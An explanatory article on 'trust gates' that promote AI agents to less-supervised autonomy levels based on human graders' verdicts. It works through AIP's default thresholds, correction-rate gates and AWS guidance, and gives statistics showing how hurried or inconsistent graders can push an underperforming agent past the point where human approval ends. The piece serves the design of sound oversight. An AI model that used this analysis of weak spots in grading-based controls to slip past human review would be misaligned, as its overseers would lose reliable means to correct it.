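# How reliable human graders are when their verdicts decide what an AI system may do

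## How human grades decide what an AI system may do

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as editing a configuration file, issuing a refund or closing a support ticket. Any organisation that runs one must decide how much it may do before a person reviews its work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat this as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They define levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator (the user directs the work and the agent helps on request) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

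Some organisations decide what an agent may do only once, when they install it. Others adjust this as the agent builds a record. The agent starts with little or no freedom, people check its work, and once enough of the work is right, the agent may act with less supervision. A rule of this kind is called a trust gate when software applies it automatically. It moves an agent to a level with more freedom (promotion) or less (demotion) according to a score. In the simplest schemes, the score comes from graders, people who examine a piece of the agent's work and record a verdict of correct, partial or incorrect.

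### A gate with its rules written out

The Agent Intent Protocol (AIP) is an open-source project for Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines. It requires agents to declare what they intend to do, and why, before they do it. The project is young. Its installation instructions point to version 0.1.0, and the default install runs in a development mode without authentication. It is a useful example because its documentation lists the default thresholds as numbers that an outsider can check by hand.

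Agent Intent Protocol's *Agent Graduation Ladder* follows one example agent through the whole scheme. The agent watches pools of machines and proposes enlarging a pool when work piles up. In its first request, the agent reports that 15 jobs have waited for 8 minutes, all 10 machines in the pool are busy, and a cap of 10 prevents the cluster from adding more. It proposes raising the cap to 20.

The agent has no say in how much freedom it gets. A gateway program receives the request and runs through a fixed series of checks, which Agent Intent Protocol's *Trust Gate* sets out in order. Slightly simplified, they are:

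1. The gateway finds the rule that covers the request's target. The rule may set a floor (the lowest level that may act there) and a ceiling (the most freedom that any agent may have there). If the rule has no such requirements, the request skips the gate.
2. It looks up the agent's level. An agent without a record counts as an Observer, the lowest level.
3. It rejects the request if the agent stands below the floor, unless the request is for grading only.
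4. It takes the lower of the agent's level and the ceiling, and reads in the graduation policy whether an agent at that level may act and whether a person must approve first. If nobody has written a policy, the agent may not act.

The example agent is new, so its request joins a queue for grading and nothing in the cluster changes. An engineer opens the request on the project's dashboard. Agent Intent Protocol's *Dashboard Walkthrough* describes a screen that shows the agent's reasoning word for word and its stated confidence, next to facts that the control software has checked independently. For a pool of machines, those facts include how many machines are in the pool and how many jobs are waiting, according to Agent Intent Protocol's *GovernedResource* guide. If the fetched data do not fit the expected format, the request goes ahead without them and the grader sees a warning. The grader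 then has only the agent's account and whatever they look up themselves. In the example, the engineer checks the cluster's metrics, agrees with the diagnosis and clicks "correct".

After each verdict, the software recomputes the agent's accuracy score, which is its total points divided by the number of verdicts. A correct verdict earns one point, a partial verdict half a point, and an incorrect verdict nothing. The example agent's first ten requests received seven correct verdicts, two partial and one incorrect. One of the partial verdicts was for a request that named the right resource but underestimated the problem. The incorrect verdict was for a false alarm about a spike that passed in two minutes. The agent's score is therefore (7 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 0.80.

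The software counts only the last 50 verdicts, so older good verdicts cannot offset a recent decline. Requests that nobody grades within seven days expire and do not count for or against the agent. The grader's choice of reason code also determines whether a verdict counts, because the software includes only verdicts coded "correct" or "wrong diagnosis".

The score then sets the level. These are the defaults, which the administrator of a cluster can change:

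| Level | Minimum accuracy | Minimum executed actions | Demotion below | What happens to a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | none | none | n/a | People grade it; nothing runs |
| Advisor | 0.70 | 0 | 0.68 | Runs if a person approves it |
| Supervised | 0.85 | 20 | 0.83 | Runs if a person approves it |
| Trusted | 0.92 | 50 | 0.90 | Runs without human approval if it passes the safety policy |
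| Autonomous | 0.97 | 100 | no buffer set | Runs without human approval if it passes the safety policy |

An agent holds the highest level for which it meets both minimums. An agent with an accuracy of 0.95 but only 10 executed actions is therefore an Advisor. Under the ladder's rule, demotion depends on accuracy alone. An Advisor, Supervised or Trusted agent loses its level only when its accuracy drops more than 0.02 below the level's minimum. This margin, the demotion buffer, stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between levels. The default policy sets no buffer for Autonomous agents. The safety policy in the last column is a set of fixed rules that can forbid particular actions at any level.

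The system treats the five levels in three ways. Advisor and Supervised requests take the same route, and so do Trusted and Autonomous ones, unless the target has a floor or ceiling that distinguishes them. The step from Supervised to Trusted matters most, because human approval ends there. In a full window of 50 verdicts, Supervised requires 42.5 points and Trusted requires 46. That difference of three and a half verdicts determines whether an agent must wait for a person or can act alone, provided it has executed enough actions.

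An administrator can use the ceiling to delay that step. In the example, the agent reaches Trusted after about six months, but the ceiling on its target is Supervised, so people still approve every change. The administrator then reviews the history and raises the ceiling, while tightening the safety policy to keep the agent away from one sensitive pool. For production systems, the guide suggests a stricter combination of a Trusted floor and a Supervised ceiling, so that only proven agents may act and a person still approves each action.

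In the walkthrough, the agent stays at Observer until it has 10 verdicts and needs 20 and 50 for the next two levels, but the stated promotion rule and the default policy set no minimum. Promotion to Advisor also requires no executed actions, so under the rule as written, a single click on "correct" gives a new agent an accuracy of 1.0 and promotes it.

The demotion example does not fit the rule either. After a model update, the agent's recent accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.82, and the walkthrough moves it from Trusted to Supervised. But 0.82 is also below Supervised's demotion line of 0.83, so the stated rule would make the agent an Advisor. Anyone who adopts the scheme should test what the software enforces. The *Trust Gate* guide's sample policy also includes separate demotion settings: a drop threshold of 0.10, a window of 20, and a grace period that prevents demotion for 24 hours after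 each promotion. With that grace period in force, an agent promoted on bad verdicts keeps its new level for at least a day.

### Permission to act and judgement of the work

AIP distinguishes an approval, which is a person's permission for one proposed action to run, from a verdict, which is a judgment of whether the work was correct. An on-call engineer may reasonably approve extra machines during an incident because the alert is real, even if the agent has the cause slightly wrong. A colleague who reads the same request after the incident may grade the diagnosis as partial. The software records the names of the approver and the grader, who may be the same person, but only the verdict enters the score.

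At the Trusted and Autonomous levels, the safety policy replaces the human approver, and people see the work only afterwards, as graders. Their verdicts are the only routine human judgement that can lower the agent's level. If they click "correct" out of habit, the gate has no other evidence that the agent has become worse. If they stop grading, the score does not change and the agent keeps its level. The policy format reserves a setting that would give verdicts less weight as they age, but the developers have left it for a future version.

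### Counting corrections instead of verdicts

A gate can also use how often people have to fix the output as a measure of quality. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose such a rule in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. At first it only observes. It then drafts in a sandbox where a supervisor reviews every output. In the next stage, a person must approve each output before it has any outside effect. Finally, the agent works alone while a person handles exceptions.

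Their measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window of N consecutive outputs that required a human correction. Entry to the sandbox takes only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion depends on these conditions:

- C1, net improvement: the correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2, low residual correction: the current rate is at or below a fixed limit.
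- Q1, the scorer gate: if a validated automatic quality scorer is available, a set proportion of the outputs in the window must reach an acceptable score.
- Human authorisation: a person has explicitly approved the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The agent is demoted automatically when the correction rate passes a limit or when its inputs look too different from those it has handled before. It must then meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja give no default values for the window size or the limits, so an operator has to choose them.

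Read literally, C1 blocks an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An operator would probably want to waive C1 once the rate is close enough to zero.

The larger difference from AIP is that a correction-rate gate counts an output as good if nobody corrects it, whereas AIP leaves ungraded requests out of the count. If a reviewer reads every draft closely in the first month but skims by the third, the number of corrections falls, and the agent appears to have improved (C1) and to need little help (C2), although its work is the same as before. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can also come from "a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully". They want operators to monitor how engaged reviewers are, and they recommend periodic seeded checks, in which work with a known answer is slipped in to test the reviewer. These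 are called planted cases in later sections.

Q1 offers some protection because an automatic scorer does not tire as a reviewer does, but the rule applies it only where such a scorer has already been validated. The authorising person helps less if they see only the falling correction rate. It is not known whether the conditions work together in practice. The paper's small pilot compared ways of producing and repairing output, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them, on 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. It did not promote any agent, and it reported no figures on agreement between raters.

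### What large vendors recommend

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends earned autonomy. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's response to a request for information that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued in January 2026. Under the fourth principle, people at first make the final decision on every high-consequence action. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened. If the records show sustained agreement, the organisation can move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and later to full autonomy, one type of operation at a time. Some limits stay in place regardless of the record, because certain consequences would be unacceptable.

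The request for outcomes is the most useful part of this advice, because a later outage or reversed payment can sometimes show that a reviewer was wrong when the decision alone could not. AWS does not say in that post how long a record has to be.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a pattern that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score places the agent in the Probation (0 to 40), Supervised (41 to 70), Trusted (71 to 90) or Autonomous (91 to 100) tier. To be promoted, an agent must stay at least 5 points above the next tier's floor for the entire window, so it needs a score of 76 to enter Trusted. It is demoted when its score falls below its current tier's floor, or immediately if its safety measure falls below a separate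 minimum, regardless of its other measures.

Most of that score comes from automatic checks. The pattern also includes planted tests of the agent's choice of tools, but no comparable test of the operators. Operators affect the score by rejecting actions. If they reject 30% of the agent's proposals, its safety measure cannot exceed 70, and if they approve everything, there is no cap. AIP, by contrast, keeps approvals out of the score entirely.

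AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the idea to US states that assess claims for food assistance, where error rates above 6% can bring federal sanctions. In the first stage, a caseworker reviews and approves every draft decision, which establishes a baseline error rate. In the second, the agent handles routine cases by itself. In the third, it gets full authority, but only over the types of case where its accuracy has stayed within the acceptable error rate. AWS expects most systems to remain in the second stage for a long time. None of these three posts reports how often such a process gave more authority to an agent that should not have had it.

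Other AWS guidance does not consider the agent's track record. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* assigns actions to three tiers (autonomous, notify, and approve) by their impact and how easily someone can reverse them. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". That warning is in tension with the claims pattern, in which a caseworker reviews every case to establish how accurate the agent is. If the warning is right, the evidence used to justify the agent's autonomy comes from the stage where reviews are most likely to be unreliable.

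Like AWS, UiPath supports using scores as a condition. Its *Automation Ops user guide* (2026) describes a policy setting that lets an organisation require a minimum score before anyone publishes an agent. This check comes before the agent starts work, so it does not measure how the agent performs on the job.

### What the score measures

A trust gate should respond to an agent's true accuracy, the share of its work that is correct. Nobody can observe this directly in ordinary use, so the gate relies on measured accuracy, the share that graders mark correct (AIP adds half credit for partial verdicts). The gap between the two depends on the grader's true-pass rate and false-pass rate. The true-pass rate, s, is the share of correct work that the grader marks correct. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of incorrect work that the grader marks correct. Both rates treat verdicts as pass or fail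 and leave out partial verdicts.

In a hypothetical example, two graders each mark the same 200 pieces of an agent's work, of which 100 are correct and 100 are incorrect. The careful grader (s = 0.97, f = 0.05) passes 97 of the correct pieces and 5 of the incorrect ones. The hurried grader (s = 0.99, f = 0.60) passes 99 of the correct pieces and 60 of the incorrect ones.

| | Correct work passed | Incorrect work passed | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
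|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful grader | 97 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Hurried grader | 99 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.795 | 0.50 |

Of the 57 extra pieces of work that the hurried grader passes, 55 are bad. The hurried grader is also slightly better at recognising good work, so an operator who heard only complaints about good work marked wrong would prefer that grader.

This kind of carelessness is the first of three grader faults that matter for a gate. In its extreme form, rubber-stamping, a grader passes work without examining it enough to notice an error.

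Even attentive graders can disagree. Two of the ten verdicts in AIP's example were "partial". A stricter grader who marked both requests incorrect would have lowered the score to 0.70, only just enough for Advisor. A more lenient one who marked both correct would have raised it to 0.90, which clears the accuracy minimum for Supervised. The agent's level could therefore depend on who was grading that fortnight, even though its work was the same.

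The remaining fault is that a grader's standards can change over time. A grader may become stricter after a bad incident, or more lenient as the agent grows familiar, and work of the same quality then gets a different verdict in June than in January. In AIP's example, a model update caused recent accuracy to fall from 0.93 to 0.82. A grader who had become stricter could have caused the same fall, and the gate would still have demoted the agent.

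## How grading errors carry a score over a threshold

A hurried grader passes some bad work by mistake, which raises an agent's score. The effect is larger for an agent that is wrong half the time than for one that is nearly ready to act alone, because the grader has more errors to miss. But when a score is just below the threshold, even a small increase can be enough to promote the agent.

An agent with a true accuracy of 0.85 should not pass a gate that requires 0.92, the default threshold at which Agent Intent Protocol ends human approval, but whether it passes depends largely on who grades it.

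### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Call the agent's true accuracy a. A grader can pass a piece of work in two ways: the work is correct and the grader recognises it, or the work is incorrect and the grader passes it anyway. The first happens in a share s × a of all cases, and the second in a share f × (1 − a). Together they give:

measured accuracy = s × a + f × (1 − a)

The careful grader (s = 0.97, f = 0.05) gives the agent a score of 0.97 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 0.83. The hurried grader (s = 0.99, f = 0.60) gives it 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15, or about 0.93. The hurried grader's score is over the threshold, although the agent's true success rate of 0.85 is 7 points below it.

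Subtracting a from both sides gives the bias, the average gap between the score and the truth:

bias = f × (1 − a) − (1 − s) × a

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the same expression for people who check language models' answers. Its first term is the false passes, which raise the score, and its second is the false fails (correct work marked incorrect), which lower it. For the careful grader, the bias is 0.0075 − 0.0255, or about −0.02. For the hurried grader, it is 0.09 − 0.0085, or about +0.08.

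The two kinds of grading error cancel when the agent's true accuracy, a, equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 0.625 for the careful grader and 0.984 for the hurried one. The careful grader slightly understates the accuracy of any agent that is right more than 62.5% of the time, while the hurried grader overstates the accuracy of almost any agent that an organisation would consider promoting.

A grader's errors also change the true accuracy an agent needs to reach a threshold. To average 0.92, an agent needs a true accuracy of about 0.95 with the careful grader but only 0.82 with the hurried one. The errors interfere more with demotion, because each point of true accuracy the agent loses lowers its average score by only s − f points, which is 0.92 of a point with the careful grader and 0.39 with the hurried one. AIP's demotion line for this level is 0.90, and the hurried grader's average score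 falls below that only when the agent's true accuracy is below 0.77. At that accuracy, the agent gets almost one request in four wrong while acting without anyone's approval.

### More verdicts do not remove the bias

With 50 verdicts, the hurried grader's score for this agent varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.036 around its average of 0.93. With 5,000 verdicts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.004, but the average is still 0.93, so the operator gets a very precise score that is still wrong.

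Adding graders may not help either. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) studies how to check a model's stated probabilities when several fallible people supply the reference labels. It shows that a larger sample generally leaves the bias in place and that averaging the labels or taking a majority vote may not remove it.

If three hurried graders make their errors independently and the majority decides, their joint false-pass rate is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, which is worse than the 0.60 of one grader alone. Their score for the agent rises to about 0.95. With three careful graders, the joint false-pass rate falls below 0.01, and the score is within 0.002 of the true value. A majority vote amplifies whatever each grader does more than half the time, so it helps only if each one already catches most errors.

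### The chance of passing a single window

AIP's gate scores the last 50 verdicts, so 0.92 means 46 passes if nobody uses "partial". The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, in which each verdict is a pass with probability m, the grader's average measured accuracy. The chance of at least 46 passes is the sum, for k from 46 to 50, of

C(50, k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(50 − k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k verdicts are passes.

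If the graders made no errors, m would be 0.85 and the agent would pass about 11% of the time, only because the sample is small. The chance falls to about 6% with the careful grader and rises to about 74% with the hurried one. With 500 verdicts and the same 92% requirement, error-free graders would almost never pass the agent, but the hurried grader would pass it about 86% of the time. When a grader's average is above the threshold, a longer record makes a wrong promotion more likely.

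These are chances for one window. A gate that recomputes the score after every verdict gives the agent further opportunities to pass.

They also assume that the verdicts are independent and that each has the same chance of being a pass. Real verdicts often come in clusters. Suppose the 50 requests come from ten incidents, with five requests each, and all five requests from an incident get the same verdict. One failed incident means five failed requests, which is too many, so the agent must pass all ten incidents. It does so about 20% of the time under error-free grading (0.85^10) and about 49% with the hurried grader. In both cases, clustering makes the outcome depend more on luck.

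Errors by different graders can cluster too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulate this by making some items hard for everyone. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes another cause. When one answer is much more common than the other, graders may all lean towards it.

### How strict grading holds back a good agent

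Grading errors can also stop an agent that deserves promotion. If an agent has a true accuracy of 0.95 and a strict grader passes 90% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work (s = 0.90, f = 0.05), its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.86. Even a flawless agent would average 0.90 with this grader and could reach the 0.92 threshold only by luck.

| Grader | Average score, true accuracy 0.85 | Chance of 46 passes in 50 | Average score, true accuracy 0.95 | Chance of 46 passes in 50 |
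|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.85 | 11% | 0.95 | 90% |
| Careful | 0.83 | 6% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Hurried | 0.93 | 74% | 0.97 | 98% |
| Strict | 0.77 | under 1% | 0.86 | 14% |

The weaker agent is more likely to pass with the hurried grader (74%) than the stronger agent is with the careful one (67%). If each team grades its own agent, the gate could easily promote the weaker agent instead of the stronger one.

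Graders can wrongly pass only incorrect work and wrongly fail only correct work, so as true accuracy rises, false passes affect the score less and false fails affect it more. At a true accuracy of 0.95, a one-point change in the false-fail rate moves the score 19 times as much as a one-point change in the false-pass rate. The hurried grader still inflates the score at a true accuracy of 0.85 because their false-pass rate is 0.60 and their false-fail rate is only 0.01.

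Platforms that look for rare violations have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If the true share is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the flagged content is flagged by mistake. For a trust gate, the rare event is an error by a good agent. If an agent errs on 1% of requests and a grader wrongly fails 1% of its correct work, the agent's apparent error rate roughly doubles.

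A good agent's failures are therefore worth rechecking. Out of 1,000 requests from the 0.95 agent, the strict grader fails 95 correct ones and about 48 incorrect ones, so two-thirds of the "incorrect" verdicts are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a similar pattern in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A human relabelling had found that 11.1% of the labels in its validation set were wrong. Among the images where all 66 of Guo's image classifiers disagreed with the label, 61% of the labels were wrong. But an operator who rechecks only the failures can only raise the score. The hurried grader's false passes would all remain, and the 0.85 agent's score would rise from 0.93 to 0.94.

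High true accuracy also makes a poor grader hard to recognise. On the 0.95 agent's work, the careful grader's verdicts are right about 97% of the time and the hurried grader's about 96%, while someone who clicked "correct" on everything would be right 95% of the time. Choi and colleagues warn of the same problem with language models that act as judges. In one of their tests, on exam questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the incorrect ones.

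### What "partial" does to the score

So far, every verdict has been a pass or a fail. A middle option lets graders move a score without making a clear mistake. In Agent Intent Protocol's example, the agent's score could have been anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how the grader read the two partial cases.

In both cases, the agent had found a real problem but not its full extent. In one request, it missed that a second pool of machines was also constrained. A grader could pass both for picking the right resource or fail both for an incomplete diagnosis.

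A partial verdict earns half a point, so grading k partial cases differently can move a score based on n verdicts by up to k/(2n) in either direction. For example, a full window with 44 correct, 4 partial and 2 incorrect verdicts gives the agent 46 points and a score of 0.92. Marking the partials correct would have raised the score to 0.96. Marking them incorrect would have lowered it to 0.88, low enough to demote an agent that already had the level.

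Nobody has defined the right answer in these cases, so more careful reading will not settle them. Chew and Williams face the same difficulty with subjective labels. They define the true label as the one an expert would assign under an agreed adjudication procedure. An operator can likewise write down what counts as partial, and true accuracy then means accuracy under that rule.

The grading procedure can matter as much as the choice of grader. Guo used two human relabellings of the same ImageNet photographs. In one, people drew a box around each noticeable object and named it. In the other, they accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. The share of original labels judged wrong was 11.1% in the first and 15.7% in the second.

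### Working back to the true accuracy

An operator who knows a grader's error rates can run the formula in reverse:

estimated true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Papers often write it in terms of sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f). It gives 0.85 for both the hurried grader, (0.9315 − 0.60) / 0.39, and the careful grader, (0.832 − 0.05) / 0.92.

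A human annotator, working blind, judged 41% of the labels wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. Guo corrected for the errors the annotator had missed, which raised the figure to 57%. The correction lowered the measured accuracy, the score a trust gate would use, from 0.59 to 0.43. If the annotator marked no correct labels as wrong, they missed about 28% of the wrong labels, less than half the hurried grader's false-pass rate.

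The correction removes bias but, according to Choi and colleagues, multiplies the score's sampling variance by about 1 / (s − f)². That factor is 1.2 for the careful grader and 6.6 for the hurried one. With the hurried grader, changing one verdict in a window of 50 moves the corrected score by 5 points. A perfect 50 out of 50 gives an impossible corrected accuracy of 1.03.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when s − f is small. If a grader passes good and bad work equally often, for example by approving everything, s − f is zero and the formula is undefined. The verdicts then contain no information about the agent's accuracy.

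*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a related failure in a study of agents that handle customer transactions. A language model acting as judge flagged no defects, so the estimated defect rate was zero or below, even though human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

### What the correction assumes

The operator must know s and f but cannot work them out from the score. A measured accuracy of 0.93 could come from the hurried grader and an agent with a true accuracy of 0.85, or from a grader with s = 0.98 and f = 0 and an agent with a true accuracy of 0.95. Choi and colleagues conclude that if the grader's reliability is unknown, one verdict per piece of work is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy. To determine it, the operator needs cases with known answers, repeated grading or further assumptions.

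A rough guess at the hurried grader's false-pass rate is risky because it changes the corrected score, which is 0.88 if the operator believes the rate is 0.50 and 0.80 if the operator believes it is 0.70.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for easy and hard cases, or that the cases used to measure them had the same mix of the two as the agent's current work. Suppose the hurried grader passes 20% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones. If two-thirds of the agent's errors are subtle, the average false-pass rate is 0.60. A software update then removes the obvious errors but adds as many subtle ones, so the agent's true accuracy stays at 0.85. The hurried grader's score rises to 0.96. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.93, so the agent still appears to have earned a promotion.

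Differences of this size occur in practice, at least with automated judges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The judge's error rate was about 2% for films on MovieLens, 8% for Yelp and 22% for Amazon. The MovieLens specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures for that catalogue were below zero.

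A grader's error rates may also change as the agent improves. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* notes that people who seldom see a positive case answer "negative" more often and so miss more real positives. If graders react to rare agent errors in the same way, their false-pass rate rises as the agent gets better. A rate measured in the agent's first weeks will then be too low by the time the agent approaches the threshold.

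Researchers often have to apply error rates measured on one group of cases to another group without being able to check that they hold there. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how well a model could tell whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points, then used the results to correct figures for 65,704 pairs of points. The test cases included no pairs of human-written reviews, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested". More test cases of the same kind would not show whether it holds. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) says of its own correction that a larger sample would narrow the interval but would not show that the error rates apply to the cases of interest.

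Pinterest draws its validation cases at random from the same stream it measures. Dobi and colleagues recommend this because error rates may be higher on risky or widely seen content, which a convenient test set can misrepresent. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. A comparable test for a trust gate is whether the likely bias is larger than the distance between the agent's score and the threshold.

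### Corrections without fixed error rates

An operator can estimate the bias by having an expert re-mark a random sample. Suppose the hurried grader passed 93% of 500 requests. The expert re-marks 100 of them and passes 85, where the grader had passed 93, so the grader overstates accuracy by an estimated 8 points. Subtracting this from the grader's score on all 500 requests gives a corrected score of 85%.

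This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a method that combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, using human labels as the truth and a language model as the fallible judge, and proved that it has a smaller variance in large samples. It also suits a gate better because the expert grades a random sample that contains the agent's current mix of easy and hard cases, so the operator does not have to assume a fixed false-pass rate. However, the operator must be willing to treat the expert's verdicts as correct.

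Chew and Williams extend the approach to cases where ordinary human labels are unreliable and an expert can settle only some of them. Their method doesn't require a model of the graders' errors or independent graders. The organisation must choose the expert's cases at random with known probabilities. It may send disputed cases more often, but it must also send some on which the graders agreed. Two hurried graders who err independently would both pass 36% of the agent's incorrect work, and an expert who saw only their disagreements would never see that work. In tests on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia discussions, the method's typical error was 10–17% lower than with the expert labels alone, provided the ordinary labels carried some usable information.

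A gate only checks whether the agent's error rate is below the limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a statistical test for making that check with an imperfect judge. On data about toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe model responses, they found a significant performance gap between practical methods, which must estimate the judge's error rates, and an ideal test that uses their exact values.

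## Measuring agreement between graders

To correct a biased score, an operator needs cases with known answers or an expert whose verdicts everyone accepts. An easier first check is to have two people grade the same work and count how often their verdicts match.

Even experts can differ widely in their verdicts. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that looks for the causes of software failures in driverless mining trucks. Two engineers compared the system's top three explanations for each of 12 past incidents with the fix that had worked. One engineer accepted at least one explanation in 9 incidents, and the other in only 4. If each incident counted as one verdict under Agent Intent Protocol's default thresholds, the first engineer's score of 0.75 would make the system an Advisor, while the second's 0.33 would leave it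 an Observer.

### Collecting comparable verdicts

The operator draws a random sample of cases, gives each one to two or more graders, and hides each grader's verdict from the others so that the verdicts are independent. The sample has to be random because cases picked for a second look, such as failures and complaints, are usually harder than the rest and make graders seem less consistent than they are.

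Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges mark 5,062 mathematical proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, compared with about 35% during the pilot, when the instructions were still changing. Seegers and colleagues shuffled the order of the cases for each engineer and hid how the system had ranked its own explanations.

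Double grading also helps an operator write the grading rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters used a draft rulebook to label about a fifth of 156 service incidents by cause. They reconciled their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. When the team independently relabelled 31 randomly chosen incidents, about 90% of the labels matched.

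Graders can discuss their differences afterwards, but the operator should compute agreement from the verdicts they gave before they talked.

### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

p_a = (cases both pass + cases both fail) / all cases compared

The weakness of percent agreement is that graders can agree by luck. Two graders who each pass 93% of the work at random, without reading it, will still agree on about 87% of cases (0.93² + 0.07²).

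Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases that the first and second graders pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different allowance for luck:

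AC1 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = 2 × π × (1 − π)

and π is the average of the two pass rates. The formulas diverge most when nearly everything passes. As the pass rate approaches 100%, the allowance for luck approaches 1 in kappa and 0 in AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports Gwet's reason for the change, which is that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. With two possible verdicts, AC1's allowance never does.

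### The careful pair and the hurried pair

Suppose two careful graders (s = 0.97, f = 0.05) and two hurried graders (s = 0.99, f = 0.60) all mark the same 1,000 pieces of work by an agent with a true accuracy of a = 0.85. If the graders in each pair make their errors independently, the share of the work that both pass is s² × a + f² × (1 − a), and the share that both fail is (1 − s)² × a + (1 − f)² × (1 − a).

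| | Careful pair | Hurried pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 800 | 887 |
| Both fail | 136 | 24 |
| Verdicts differ | 64 | 89 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Percent agreement and AC1 are nearly the same for the hurried pair and the careful pair, although each hurried grader misses 60% of the bad work and each careful grader misses 5%. Both measures mostly reflect shared passes, which are common because most of the agent's work is good. An operator who saw only those two rows would probably accept either pair.

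Kappa does distinguish the two pairs, because they differ in how often they agree on failures. When one careful grader fails a piece of work, the other also fails it 81% of the time, compared with 35% for the hurried pair. This percentage is easy to compute and explain, and it measures agreement on the verdicts that matter most for a gate.

### When nearly everything passes

The measures behave differently as the agent improves, even if the graders do not change at all:

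| True accuracy | Pair | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Careful | 94% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.85 | Hurried | 91% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | Careful | 94% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | Hurried | 96% | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | Careful | 94% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | Hurried | 98% | 0.11 | 0.97 |

At a true accuracy of 0.95, the hurried pair scores higher than the careful pair on both percent agreement and AC1. Kappa still ranks the careful pair higher, but that pair's value falls from 0.77 to 0.22. The careful pair's kappa on the best agent is lower than the hurried pair's on the worst. An operator who compared this year's kappa with last year's could conclude that the graders had become careless when only the agent had improved.

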